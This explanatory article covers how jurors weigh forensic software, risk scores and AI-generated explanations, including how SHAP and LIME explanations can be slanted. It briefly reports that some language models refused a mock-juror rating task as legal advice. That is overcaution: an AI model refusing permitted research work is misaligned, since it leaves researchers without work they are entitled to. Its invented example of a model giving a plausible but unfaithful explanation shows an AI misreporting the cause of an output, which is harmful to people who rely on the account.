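# How Jurors Weigh Algorithmic Evidence and AI-Generated Explanations

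## What jurors are asked to do with a machine's output

Algorithmic evidence is a conclusion offered in court that comes wholly or partly from a computer program or statistical instrument. For example, a crime laboratory runs software on a mixed DNA sample and reports how strongly the result points to the defendant, or a psychologist enters a prisoner's age and criminal record into a scoring instrument and testifies about the chance of another offence. Jurors often decide how much weight to give these results, as do lay judges who sit beside professional judges in countries such as Germany and Japan. Researchers call both *lay fact-finders*, meaning people without special training who decide the facts of a case.

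A juror hears the program's output, sometimes with an explanation of how the program reached it, hears the other side challenge it, and must decide how much it should change her belief about what happened. That amount is the *weight* of the evidence. She cannot rerun the program, and few jurors could follow its code if they had it. Psychologists, lawyers and computer scientists have studied how much weight people give such outputs in practice, whether the explanations that persuade them are accurate, and whether a party who wants a particular verdict can exploit inaccurate ones.

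### Scores, forensic software and explanations

A *risk score* is a number or category, computed from a person's recorded characteristics, that estimates the chance of future offending. Judges see these scores far more often than jurors do, mostly at bail and sentencing hearings, but some American jurors see them in trials over whether to confine a person beyond the end of a sentence for a sexual offence. For example, 30 of every 100 released prisoners with a given score might have reoffended. A juror learns that the man in front of her resembles those prisoners on the recorded items, and she has to decide what follows about him without being able to find out during the trial whether the estimate is right.

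Forensic software analyzes evidence of past events. The leading example is *probabilistic genotyping*, which estimates how strongly a mixed or degraded DNA sample points to a given person. The Federal Judicial Center, the research and education agency of the US federal courts, explains the method in its guide *Probabilistic Genotyping Systems for Low-Quality and Mixture Forensic Samples*. When several people touch a surface, their genetic markers overlap in the resulting profile, so many combinations of people could account for it. The analyst enters an assumed number of contributors. The program simulates possible combinations of genotypes, calculates how likely each is to produce the observed profile, and returns one number for the strength of the evidence that the suspect is among the contributors.

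Jurors can't detect many possible errors from that number alone. A four-person mixture can look like a two-person one, so the analyst may assume the wrong number of contributors. The programs tend to assume that the contributors are unrelated, but brothers share many markers. The software returns a result for any sample, however poor, and a second run on the same sample can give a slightly different figure. Rival programs sometimes contradict each other. Outside auditors of the Forensic Statistical Tool, which New York City's DNA laboratory wrote for itself, found faults in its code that mattered in individual cases. The tool is no longer in use.

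Explanations written by or about AI systems are the newest material jurors are asked to assess. An AI system may match a face, flag a transaction or attribute a document, and a party may then offer reasons for the output. If the system is a *glass-box model*, one simple enough for a person to follow its whole calculation, the calculation is the explanation. A juror can add up the points on a ten-item checklist, for example. Large neural networks are too complex to follow this way, so the reasons come as a *post-hoc explanation*, an account of the output made afterward by a separate method or by the model itself. The juror then has to assess both the output and the explanation, and either can be wrong while the other is right.

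### The judge's question and the juror's

Before jurors can weigh a piece of evidence, a judge must decide whether they may hear it, a question called *admissibility*. In US federal courts, *Rule 702* (2023) of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert testimony. The party that calls an expert must persuade the judge that four things are more likely true than not: the expert's knowledge will help the jury, the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data, it is the product of reliable principles and methods, and the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case. Rule 702 covers expert witnesses, and a proposed Rule 707 would extend its requirements to machine output offered without an expert.

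The rule draws on *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, the 1993 decision in which the Supreme Court made trial judges responsible for keeping out unreliable expert testimony. The Court told judges to consider whether the technique has been or could be tested, whether it has been peer reviewed and published, its known or potential error rate, whether standards control its use, and whether the relevant scientific community generally accepts it. Judges may also consider other factors. In 1999 the Court extended their responsibility to all expert testimony, including testimony from nonscientists. Courts in some states still consider only general acceptance.

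A judge can admit a result without deciding that it is correct. According to the drafters' notes to the rule, reliability is a lower standard than correctness, so a judge may admit testimony from two experts who contradict each other and leave the jury to choose between them.

The line between admissibility and weight has been disputed. For two decades, many federal courts treated gaps in an expert's data, or poor application of a sound method, as points for the jury to consider. According to the notes to the December 2023 amendment, those rulings applied the rules incorrectly. The reporter to the drafting committee, in *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* (2024), traces the mistake partly to *Daubert* itself. Judges could quote its line about cross-examination as the remedy for shaky evidence to support a liberal rule, or its passages on gatekeeping to support a strict one.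 The amendment put the more-likely-than-not standard into the text to make it explicit.

For DNA software, the judge and jury now divide the work roughly as follows. Suppose the analyst assumed three contributors and the defence expert thinks there were four. The judge decides whether the analyst's use of the program was more likely than not reliable. If not, the jury never hears the program's result. If so, the jury hears both experts and considers any remaining doubt about the assumption of three contributors when deciding how much weight to give the result.

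The notes justify this screening by saying that jurors may lack the specialised knowledge to judge whether a method is reliable, or whether an expert's conclusion goes further than the method allows. *Daubert* placed more trust in jurors, and named cross-examination, contrary evidence and careful instruction as the traditional means of attacking weak but admissible evidence. Experiments can test the predictions in both positions. The reporter remarks that experts often overstate their conclusions because a qualified opinion makes less impression on a fact-finder, even when the qualification is proper. His committee considered expressly banning overstatement but settled for a milder change of wording.

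### Odds before and after

To say that jurors give a result too much or too little weight, a researcher needs some idea of the right amount. For forensic software the usual yardstick is the *likelihood ratio*: how many times more probable the evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is true. In the DNA case the hypotheses are that the defendant contributed to the mixture and that he did not. A ratio of 1 means that the evidence favours neither. The ratio enters the reckoning by multiplication, as *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons* sets it out for ammunition:

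odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

A juror might think, based on the other evidence, that the odds are 1 to 100 that the defendant's DNA is in the mixture, a probability of about 1%. If the laboratory then reports a likelihood ratio of 1,000, she should multiply her odds by 1,000, which gives 10 to 1, or about 91%. If she had started at 1 to 10,000, the same report would have raised her odds only to 1 to 10, or about 9%. A juror who hears "1,000" and concludes that the odds are 1,000 to 1 has ignored the odds she started with.

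The juror has to set the starting odds herself. The expert testifies only about the likelihood ratio, and as *Bayesian Hierarchical Random Effects Models in Forensic Science* explains, a forensic scientist usually cannot comment on the resulting odds because they depend on the rest of the case. The Federal Judicial Center warns that the ratio is not the probability of guilt or innocence. The juror also needs other evidence to connect the DNA to the crime, because a man may have left his DNA on a door handle a week before the burglary, and the software does not address that possibility.

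If the juror who began at odds of 1 to 100 ends up 60% sure, her odds are now 60 to 40, or 1.5. Her *effective likelihood ratio* is her odds after the evidence divided by her own odds before it, which is 1.5 divided by 0.01, or 150. She has treated a result with a likelihood ratio of 1,000 as if the ratio were 150. Researchers usually compute the effective ratio from odds of guilt, which equal the odds that the DNA is the defendant's only when nothing else in the case is in dispute.

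The measure is useful because it puts the juror and the software on the same scale, but it depends on knowing the odds she started with. If they were actually 1 to 1,000, then ending at 60% means an effective ratio of 1,500, and she has given the evidence too much weight rather than too little. The reported ratio may also be the wrong benchmark. If there is a one in 200 chance that a laboratory mix-up would attribute the same profile to a person who left no DNA at the scene, the evidence is about six times as probable under the innocent hypothesis as the software calculated. The true ratio would then be about 167 instead of 1,000, and the juror who used 150 would have weighed the evidence fairly well.

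Forensic work also doesn't always produce large likelihood ratios. *Quantifying the strength of firearms comparisons based on error rate studies* describes a pair of fired bullets or cartridge cases that 32 examiners called an identification, 15 called inconclusive and 6 excluded as coming from a common source. The likelihood ratio was about 8. A juror who starts with odds of 1 to 100 that the pair share a source should end with a probability of about 7%, even if the word "identification" suggests a higher one.

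### Faithful, plausible and persuasive

No such arithmetic exists for an explanation. What matters is whether it reports what caused the system's output and whether it makes sense to the listener, and an explanation can do one without the other. In an invented case, a program compares an anonymous threatening letter with a defendant's emails and returns "same author". It does so because of a formatting quirk that both texts got from the same version of a word processor, which half the town uses. An account that named the quirk would be a *faithful explanation*, because it would report the actual cause of the output. A language model is then prompted to explain the match, and its output cites the misspelling of "definitely" and the lack of semicolons in both texts. This is a *plausible explanation*, because people find it sensible, and the misspellings are real. It is also unfaithful, because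 the program would still return "same author" if an engineer corrected the spelling and ran it again.

*Persuasiveness* is how far an explanation moves people towards accepting the output it explains, and it need not follow from plausibility or faithfulness. A juror whose brother also misspells "definitely" may find an explanation based on that misspelling sensible and remain unconvinced. A coloured bar that reads 99.7% gives her no reason to accept the match, yet it might bring her close to voting to convict. The faithful explanation would probably lead her to discount the match, and she would be right to, so the prosecution has little reason to look for it.

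Such gaps occur in real systems. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reviews research in which language models' step-by-step reasoning omitted features of the input that systematically affected their answers. The faithfulness of the reasoning varied considerably between tasks and models.

Experimenters measure the difference in a few ways. *Simulatability* is how much an explanation helps a person predict what the system will do on other inputs. Someone told about the formatting quirk could predict that the program would miss a letter the defendant wrote by hand, while someone told about the spelling would probably predict the opposite. *Reliance* is how often people adopt a system's answer, right or wrong, and *false trust* is accepting the answer when it is wrong. An explanation that raises reliance may have helped people or may only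 have persuaded them to accept the output. Experimenters can tell which by looking at the cases where the system erred.

### How researchers study jurors

Some researchers use formal models, in which they state assumptions about a juror, a witness and what each of them knows, and derive what must follow. The conclusions are only as reliable as the assumptions, and the derivation cannot show whether real jurors satisfy them.

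Most of the experiments use *mock jurors*, participants who read or watch a staged case and give a verdict or a rating. The simplest cases are a few pages of text. The experimenter changes one line, such as the size of a likelihood ratio, assigns the versions at random, and can then attribute a difference in the ratings to that line. Hundreds of people can take part in an afternoon, but they know that nobody will go to prison, they don't see witnesses testify, and they usually decide alone. *Mock Juries, Real Trials*, a critique of the field's methods, notes that most mock-jury studies include no deliberation, and that of 28 studies on whether people who believe myths about rape are less willing to convict, two had participants deliberate.

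How much this matters is debatable. *Admissibility of Prior Sexual History Evidence* defends the use of single readers in experiments by citing work in which student and community samples differed negligibly and at most 15% of jurors changed their minds in deliberation. But 15% of a twelve-person jury is nearly two people, and where a verdict must be unanimous, two jurors can determine whether the jury reaches one.

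A better simulation has participants watch a trial and then deliberate. Ipsos' *Getting inside the jury room* describes the largest in the United Kingdom. In 2018, 863 people in Edinburgh and Glasgow watched an hour-long film of a fictional trial and deliberated in 64 juries, which the researchers varied by size, available verdicts and required majority. *Individual versus group decision making* describes care over smaller details. Actors swapped the roles of the opposing experts, jurors received a state's standard instructions, and lawyers checked the script for realism. Such designs are expensive, and they yield few verdicts. When juries decide as groups, 863 people supply only 64 verdicts, and a study with so few can easily miss a modest effect. An hour-long film also can't fully reproduce a week in court.

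Experiments outside court come mainly from computer science. Participants see a system's answer to a question, with or without an explanation, and choose whether to accept it. Because the experimenters know the right answer, they can directly measure when participants trust a wrong one, which isn't possible in a mock trial that has no correct answer. But these experiments have no defendant, no burden of proof, and no opponent with a motive to expose the error.

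Interviews and post-trial surveys reach people who really served, but what jurors remember and are willing to admit can differ from how they decided. Trial records, such as verdicts, transcripts and conviction rates, come from real cases with real stakes, but they don't include jurors' reasons. Cases in which prosecutors use DNA software also differ from other cases in many ways that researchers don't control. Listening in on juries would be the obvious remedy, but statutes in England, Scotland and Canada prevent it. One research project in Arizona did gain access to live deliberations, in civil cases. *Mock Juries, Real Trials* proposes, as a compromise, having mock jurors sit through a real trial and deliberate on it separately.

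The research method can change the answer. A British programme that surveyed real jurors after trial found that hardly any believed those same myths about rape, while a review of mock-jury studies found overwhelming evidence that jurors do believe them.

### Language models as simulated jurors

Some researchers now use language models in place of human participants. They give a model a case file, sometimes with a description of the juror it should imitate, and record its verdict. The method is fast and costs very little, and companies already sell simulated juries to trial lawyers. But the results are evidence about language models, and nobody can tell whether they hold for people without also asking people.

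Where researchers have compared language models with human jurors on legal material, the match is poor. *LLMs as Jurors* (Sun, Zappalà and colleagues, 2025) reran a mock-juror experiment on a sexual assault case with three models, collecting 2,304 responses to the same eight-page transcripts. The models returned a guilty verdict 21% of the time, compared with 49% for the human participants. Yet the models' average estimate of the probability of guilt was higher, at about 64 on a scale of 100, compared with 59 for the humans. The models' estimates also varied far less, with standard deviations between 3 and 12 points, compared with 22 to 32 for the human groups. A simulation that loses most of the disagreement among jurors leaves out much of what a trial lawyer would want to know.

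Harrington and Stillwell (2026), in *Michael Scott Is Not a Juror*, asked hundreds of people to rate how incriminating four pieces of criminal evidence were, from 0 to 10, and then gave three commercial models the same people's demographic profiles. Individual human ratings differed from the group's mean by an average of 2.03 points. The models' errors averaged 2.52 for GPT-4.1, 2.93 for Gemini and 3.36 for Claude. Claude rated the evidence well below the human level and Gemini somewhat above it. In early trials, some systems refused the task as legal advice, and one presented a character from a television comedy as a juror. An open model came closer to the human ratings after the researchers trained it further on their human data.

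More capable models will not necessarily be better stand-ins for human jurors. The University of Turku's *AI models show promise in evaluating complex forensic evidence in legal contexts* (2025) describes work in which language models took the place of people in an earlier experiment on firearms testimony. Unlike the human jurors, the models did not convict when the firearms evidence was inconclusive, and models with added forensic knowledge were even more cautious. The researchers present this as a point in favour of AI assistance in court, and it may be one. But the models' better reasoning made them inaccurate predictors of how human jurors treat an inconclusive result.

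Hullman and colleagues make the general case against substituting models for human participants. In the largest comparison they review, covering 156 published experiments, models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects. They also gave statistically significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people, so a researcher who relied on them could find effects in most cases, whether or not people showed them. On socially sensitive topics such as race and gender, which often come up in trials, models reproduced only 42% of effects, down from 77%. Even small errors can mislead if they vary with the thing being studied. A model trained on published mock-juror studies may also be repeating their results. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, found that model and human answers diverged when slight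 changes of wording altered a question's meaning, and they advise checking a model against people for every new use. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter* (2026), which benchmarks simulated jurors without group discussion, warns that the differences it found between models may not hold after the models are updated.

The best argument for simulation concerns the direction of effects, not their size. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) simulated three foreign-policy experiments in which people had decided alone or in groups. The simulated groups moved in the same direction as the human groups in five of six comparisons. This supports the modest recommendation of using simulation to choose which treatments to test on people. A researcher with twenty ways of wording a likelihood ratio and money to test three could reasonably use simulation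 to choose the three.

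## Formal arguments: why a convincing explanation need not be the true one

Even without testing real or simulated jurors, researchers can ask how much an explanation could tell a juror in principle. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) concluded that post-hoc explanations tell her very little when the party supplying them wants a particular result. Many explanations fit the same output, and the methods give no reason to prefer one of them, so the supplier can choose.

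The argument depends on who is explaining to whom. A company that develops software for detecting skin cancer works closely with the doctors who will use it. Both want correct diagnoses, so the company has good reason to look for the most informative explanation. Bordt and colleagues call this a cooperative context. A bank that has refused a loan does best with an explanation that nobody can contest, because the customer may use it to challenge the refusal. They call this an adversarial context and include bail and sentencing decisions among the examples. Jury trials are also adversarial by design.

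In everyday life, people learn whom to believe partly from how earlier explanations turned out. A mechanic whose explanations keep proving wrong loses customers, so he has a reason to get them right. Bordt and colleagues point out that this reason disappears when the exchange happens only once. A software company's expert may testify in fifty trials, but each jury hears him in one, and the jurors won't know how his earlier explanations fared unless the opposing lawyer tells them.

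### One score, several correct explanations

Suppose a risk score is simple enough for a juror to compute herself. It gives 2 points for each prior arrest and adds 6 points if the person is under 25. A 22-year-old defendant with 3 prior arrests scores 6 + 6 = 12, and an expert has to explain why the score is high.

The answer depends on the comparison. A young person without arrests scores 6, so the defendant's excess is 6 points, and all of it is due to his arrests. An older person with 3 arrests also scores 6, and against that person the whole excess is due to the defendant's age. Both statements are arithmetically correct. The state's expert can testify that the score is high because of the man's record. The defence expert can testify that it is high because he is young, which he will outgrow. Neither has said anything false, and other comparisons give other answers again:

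| Compared with a person who is | That person's score | Defendant's excess | Due to arrests | Due to age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| under 25, no arrests | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 25 or over, 3 arrests | 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 25 or over, no arrests | 0 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| 25 or over, 5 arrests | 10 | 2 | −4 | 6 |

Against an older person with 5 arrests, the defendant's record even counts in his favour.

Explanation software usually compares a person with a group. SHAP, one of the most widely used tools, reports how much each feature of a person's record moved the output away from the group's average. For this score, that is the defendant's points minus the group's average points. Suppose the expert chooses everyone booked into the county jail last year, who had an average of 4 arrests and half of whom were under 25. That group averages 8 points for arrests and 3 for age, so the explanation gives −2 for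 arrests and +3 for age. If the expert instead chooses the county's general population, where few people have arrests and most are over 25, arrests and age each add nearly 6. Bordt and colleagues show the same effect with invented data on two groups of people. When they changed the comparison group from the person's own group to everyone, SHAP moved almost all the credit from one feature to the other.

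When features work together, the credit each one gets can depend on the order in which we change them, even with a fixed comparison. Suppose a different score gives 6 points to anyone who is under 25 and has an arrest, and 0 to everyone else. If we take an older person with no arrests and change the age first, the score stays at 0, and adding the arrest then raises it to 6, so the arrest seems to get all the credit. If we add the arrest first, age gets all the credit. SHAP averages over all the possible orders using the Shapley value, a rule that game theorists developed for dividing revenue among cooperating players. Here it would give each feature 3 points. That is a reasonable convention, but the score itself has no rule that gives 3 points for either feature.

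These explanations cite age and arrests, which both affect the score, whereas the story in the threatening-letter case cited a misspelling of "definitely" that made no difference to the program's output. A supplier can therefore mislead just by choosing among faithful statements. A lawyer who checks each statement for errors will find none, so the useful question in cross-examination is "compared with whom?"

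### What else the supplier can choose

With real systems, the supplier can choose more than the comparison group. LIME, another common tool, makes many altered copies of a person's record, sees how the system scores them, and fits a simple weighted formula to the results. Other tools look for a counterfactual, a small change that would have reversed the decision, such as an income 10,000 euros higher. Bordt and colleagues applied four such tools to one model's prediction of one person's income. SHAP gave a large share of the credit to age, while DiCE, which uses counterfactuals, gave the largest share to capital gains. On a set of credit records with 20 features, they found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for every applicant, so a bank could give each applicant the explanation least awkward for the bank.

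The supplier often chooses the model too. A linear model and a random forest, which combines many decision trees, made the same prediction for 94% of patients in a set of diabetes records, but their explanations could differ even for a patient on whom they agreed. A developer with two equally accurate models can therefore choose the one whose explanations look better, and an outside examiner would struggle to show that this was improper.

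Another of their tests is more relevant to jurors who take a sensible explanation as a sign that the system works. They trained a classifier to diagnose breast cancer, and it was right 96% of the time. They trained another of the same kind on random diagnoses, and it was right only 36% of the time. The SHAP explanations of the two classifiers were hard to tell apart.

An examiner can reject a method whose explanations stay the same whatever the model does, and a review of the code can catch some deliberate tampering. But she cannot show that one of two reasonable explanations is more correct, because there is no correct explanation to compare them with. Bordt and colleagues say that a complicated model generally has no "true internal reason" for its output. That seems too strong if it means that nothing can be known about causes, since an examiner can show that changing the defendant's age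 changes his score. But the claim does hold when lawyers ask, as they are likely to, how much of the result each factor accounts for.

For these reasons an explanation deserves limited weight, which the likelihood ratio measures. Suppose a juror puts the odds that a face match is correct at 4 to 1, and the company that sells the software could produce a convincing explanation for 95% of its correct matches and 90% of its wrong ones. A convincing explanation should then multiply her odds by 95/90, or about 1.06, raising them to 4.2 to 1. If she reacts as though the ratio were 5, her odds rise to 20 to 1 and her confidence goes from 80% to 95%. The correct ratio gets closer to 1 as the company gains more freedom to search for explanations.

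### What later tests of the tools found

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed that the owner of a biased model can get common explanation tools to give innocuous accounts of it. SHAP still had this weakness in a test in *Rule of Thumb* (2026), which compares a new explanation method with SHAP and LIME. On a deliberately disguised model, SHAP ranked a decoy feature first in 87% of its explanations and race first in 4%. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes one repair.

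Someone can get a convenient explanation without disguising the model. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) kept their models the same and changed only how they recorded the inputs, in ways a data analyst might choose for ordinary reasons. For one person in a set of US census records, age was the most important feature when entered in years. When they grouped ages into 12 equal bands, age dropped to fifth place and its weight fell from 0.99 to 0.37, though the explanation still agreed with the model's prediction. In other cases, age moved by as many as 20 places. Combining White and Asian people, or White and Black people, into one category could reduce the importance of race almost to zero. They give the example of a lender who fears an age discrimination lawsuit and explains the same model using only two age groups, under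 50 and 50 or over.

Patel's *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) added a control to this kind of test. SHAP's general-purpose version and LIME both rely on random sampling, so rerunning either tool can change its explanation. Patel trained a random forest on 1994 census records, grouped ages into 3, 5 or 10 bands, and compared how much the grouping changed 120 people's explanations with how much rerunning the tools changed them. Depending on the bands, 45% to 94% of people got a SHAP explanation that differed by clearly more than rerunning would account for, although the model's prediction about them stayed the same. LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than SHAP from one run to the next. In four of the six conditions, grouping changed LIME's raw weight for age no more than a rerun did.

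Other results in the same experiment are more reassuring. The order of the features hardly changed, and a typical person's top three remained the top three. Patel also proved that, for SHAP, grouping the ages is mathematically the same as giving the unchanged model slightly different ages, so part of the movement comes from the altered inputs and not from the tool. The two studies used different census records and models, and the 20-place shift that Hwang and colleagues report is an extreme, while Patel's rankings describe the typical case. An expert who groups ages without thinking about it will probably get something close to the typical case, but one who tries several groupings before writing his report can find the extreme.

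The opposing party might hope to catch a false explanation by checking it against the system's decisions. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) proved that this can take a "potentially exorbitant number of queries". They treat an explanation of one decision as a simple rule together with a region, the set of similar people for whom the rule should hold. An auditor tests the rule on other people in the region and counts how often the system decides otherwise. But when a system uses many features, the regions tend to be tiny. If a region covers one person in a million, the auditor has to collect about a million decisions to expect one from inside it. Without any such decisions, she cannot tell a sound explanation from an invented one.

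The proof covers LIME and similar tools but not SHAP, which does not define such a region. An explanation can also pass the audit, because its rule matches the system's decisions, and still mislead in some other way. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that an auditor needs access to the model itself, or even to its training data. A defence expert may have far less than the auditor they imagine, perhaps only one decision about one defendant if the court treats the software as a trade secret. Bordt and colleagues add that an examiner who can query the system no longer needs its owner's explanations, because she can change a suspect's recorded race or age herself and see whether the answer changes.

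### The case for a glass box

In *The Right to a Glass Box* (2024), law professor Brandon Garrett and computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, both at Duke University, would require most criminal cases to use models that don't need post-hoc explanations. They call these glass-box models *interpretable*, and models that rely on post-hoc explanations merely *explainable*.

American judges have often allowed the prosecution to use software that the defence could not examine. A Pennsylvania appeals court refused a request for independent scientists to review a DNA program, reasoning that the company could not market it if it were available for free. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider COMPAS, a commercial risk score, at sentencing even though its maker kept secret how it weighs the factors, but required a written warning to go with the score. Garrett and Rudin argue that a warning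 doesn't help anyone check whether the score is right for the person being sentenced. They think judges tolerate secrecy because judges believe they must choose between a model people can understand and an accurate one.

They argue that this choice does not exist for data in tables, such as ages and counts of convictions. COMPAS can take in up to 137 items, but a one-sentence rule predicted rearrest just as well. The rule flags anyone who has more than three prior crimes, is 18 to 20 and male, or is 21 to 23 with two or three prior crimes, and it clears everyone else. Garrett and Rudin explain results like this by arguing that arrest within two years depends heavily on chance, so many different models predict it about equally well, and at least one of them is likely to be simple.

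Simple models also make errors in the data easier to find, and criminal records contain many errors. In 2021 Virginia's sentencing commission found that 68% of its larceny cases did not record the value of the stolen goods. New Mexico has scored the risk of new criminal activity before trial on a sheet with a maximum of 13 points. A pending charge at the time of the offence adds 3 points, an age of 22 or less adds 2, a prior felony conviction adds 1, and a few other items make up the rest. If a clerk has entered somebody else's felony, the defendant's lawyer can find the extra point and cross it out, which she could not do with a secret score that showed her only the total. She can also see that the current charge adds nothing, which a judge might not expect.

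Garrett and Rudin argue that post-hoc explanations can do harm, because even a wrong explanation can lend authority to the system. They note that in image recognition, the explanation often highlights edges in the picture and looks the same whether the system was right or wrong. Such an explanation has a likelihood ratio of about 1, however much it impresses a jury. They also say that explanations tend to fail on close cases, where people need them most.

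The right they propose is a strong presumption, which the government could overcome by showing something like a compelling interest. They accept that black boxes may one day perform much better, in which case a court could admit one with explanations attached. The government would have to prove this.

Much of the evidence that interpretable models are as accurate as opaque ones comes from Rudin's own research group, although Julia Dressel and Hany Farid also matched COMPAS, using only two features. A model can match an opaque one and still be inaccurate, and a judge who can see every weight on a points sheet may not know how often it is wrong, so Garrett and Rudin also demand published testing. The claim of equal accuracy is weakest for images and sound. Garrett and Rudin concede that neural networks work best there, and they rely on networks designed to show which part of a picture resembled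 which training example. In one study, such a network identified birds as accurately as the opaque alternatives. But a juror who is told that part of one photograph resembles part of another has much less to check than one who is given a column of points.

A glass-box model can also be described in slanted ways. The score in the worked example is a glass box, and two experts could still give opposite accounts of it. Because the formula is disclosed, the other side or a juror can derive both accounts from it by hand. Bordt and colleagues expect such models to be harder to manipulate, but in 2022 they knew of no research that had tested them between parties with opposing interests.

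### Believing a system that nobody understands

Forensic laboratories already use neural networks to compare faces and voices, and no points sheet can replace those networks. Durán, van der Vloed and colleagues (2024) defend the practice in *From understanding to justifying*. Durán works at Delft University of Technology and his co-authors at the Netherlands Forensic Institute. Their position, *computational reliabilism*, is that we are justified in believing a system's output if we have good grounds for thinking the system reliable, whether or not anyone understands how it works. Similarly, a forecast of rain is a good reason to carry an umbrella, even though most people could not explain the meteorology behind it.

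In a face comparison, the likelihood ratio is what needs justifying. The network gives two pictures a similarity score, such as 0.8. The examiner then collects pairs of pictures taken in similar conditions, some showing one person twice and some showing two people, and checks how common that score is in each set. If 8% of the same-person pairs score about 0.8, and 0.1% of the different-person pairs do, the likelihood ratio is 80. Nobody has to know why the network gave 0.8, but the pairs do have to resemble the case. For example, testing a voice system only on native speakers of American English gives little reason to believe its result about someone with a foreign accent.

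Durán and colleagues look for three types of grounds. Technical grounds include error rates, test data that match the case, and careful software development. Scientific grounds concern whether the task makes sense. Recognising faces and voices does, since people recognise each other by both every day. Social grounds are peer review, acceptance in the field, agreed standards and the certification of experts. Durán and colleagues expect judges and jurors to rely mostly on the social grounds because the technical ones are hard for outsiders to assess.

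A system can be accurate and come with an explanation, yet still be unreliable as evidence. In a notorious 2016 study, Wu and Zhang presented a system that sorted photographs of faces into criminals and non-criminals, and reported an accuracy of about 90%. An expert could easily have explained its results by pointing to the curve of a nose or the distance between the eyes. But the criminals' photographs came from the police and the others from the web, so the system may have learned to recognise the type of photograph. The idea that a face reveals criminality is also pseudoscience that researchers rejected long ago. A juror who asked only whether the system was accurate and whether somebody could explain it would have accepted it.

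This view's weak point is its reliance on social grounds. Several New York courts admitted results from the city's Forensic Statistical Tool before a federal judge ordered the laboratory to disclose the faulty code. According to Garrett and Rudin, the FBI used faulty calculations in its DNA statistics for more than fifteen years, and outsiders could not detect the errors because the bureau had not published the figures. In both cases, officials had accepted software that was wrong. Durán and colleagues recognise that a few indicators can count for too much, and that nobody has an objective way to weigh one against another. Yet they suggest putting more emphasis on social grounds when a company keeps its methods secret, even though those grounds failed in New York. It would be better to have less confidence in the software's results when its methods are secret.

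Both camps want independent testing, and neither thinks a post-hoc explanation is enough. They disagree about whether good test results can make up for steps that nobody can inspect. If Garrett and Rudin are right about accuracy, the question hardly arises for risk scores, because a court can have both good test results and steps it can inspect. For a face comparison, a court may have only the test results. Good results show a juror how often the system errs in conditions like those of the case, but not whether it erred in this comparison. She can't be sure that a human examiner got it right either. He can give reasons for his conclusion but may not be able to say how often he is wrong.

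### From possible to frequent

The arithmetic of the two comparisons proves that a party can mislead with true statements, and the tests of SHAP and LIME show that the means to do so are easy to get. Neither result establishes how often jurors are misled, which also depends on what people do. An expert has to look for the slanted explanation, the judge has to admit it, the other side has to miss it or answer it badly, and the jurors have to give it more weight than it deserves. The formal arguments are compatible with very different success rates. If these four steps were independent and each happened half the time, about one attempt in sixteen would succeed. If each happened nine times in ten, about two in three would.

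The formal arguments also don't account for jurors' existing attitudes. A juror may discount anything a paid expert says, or ignore the explanation and rely on the witness who saw the car. Only experiments that show people slanted explanations can measure these effects. The arguments are even less informative about language models that explain their own answers in fluent prose, because nearly all of the examples concern tables of features, and people may react quite differently to a paragraph of reasons than to a chart of weights.

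## Mock-juror experiments on risk scores

Experiments with transparent risk scores can show whether people use such scores well. Psychologists have based many of these experiments on American hearings about whether to confine a man after he has served his sentence for a sexual offence.

### From a criminal record to a percentage

Evaluators in these hearings commonly use the Static-99R, a list of ten facts about an adult man who has committed a sexual offence. Public Safety Canada's *Static-99R Coding Rules* (2016) sets out how to score them. Two items are the man's age at release and whether he has ever lived with a partner for two years. Five concern his criminal history, including earlier sexual offences and convictions for other violence. The last three are whether any victim was unrelated to him, a stranger, or male.

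The evaluator adds up the points. For example, a 37-year-old man, whose age neither adds nor removes points, once lived with a partner for several years. Courts had sentenced him for theft on four occasions before he assaulted a woman he had never met. He gets 1 point for the sentencing dates, 1 because the victim was unrelated to him and 1 because she was a stranger, for a total of 3. Men of 60 or over lose 3 points, so a total can be negative.

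The evaluator then looks up the total in a table of what happened to other men after release. Helmus, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Static-99R & Static-2002R Evaluators' Workbook*, give one set of rates for ordinary groups of released men and another for groups with unusually high risk or need:

| Score | Men who score lower | New sexual charge or conviction in 5 years, ordinary groups | In 20 years (projected), ordinary groups | In 5 years, high-risk groups |
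|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.9% | 3.2% | 6.3% | 9.0% |
| 3 | 57.1% | 6.5% | 12.5% | 14.0% |
| 6 | 92.4% | 17.6% | 31.2% | 25.7% |
| 8 | 98.5% | 31.0% | 50.3% | 36.3% |

An expert can therefore describe the man who scores 3 as having a 6.5% risk or, with the high-risk table and a 20-year period, a 26.8% risk. The choice of comparison group matters here as much as it does for explanations of opaque models. The verbal labels can change too. A score of 1 is "low" risk on the UNC School of Government's *Static-99R Coding Form* but "average" in the 2021 workbook. Helmus and colleagues encourage evaluators to use neutral names such as "Level III" because ordinary words provoke emotional reactions.

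The instrument is moderately accurate. A randomly chosen man who reoffended will have a higher score than a randomly chosen man who did not about 70% of the time.

A juror can use the table's percentage without supplying starting odds, as she would have to with a likelihood ratio. If the table fits the man, her only reason to depart from 6.5% would be facts that the ten items leave out, such as a threat he made last month. The coding rules tell evaluators to report such facts beside the score but never to change the score because of them, since the research behind the rates doesn't apply to an altered score.

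### What the hearing asks

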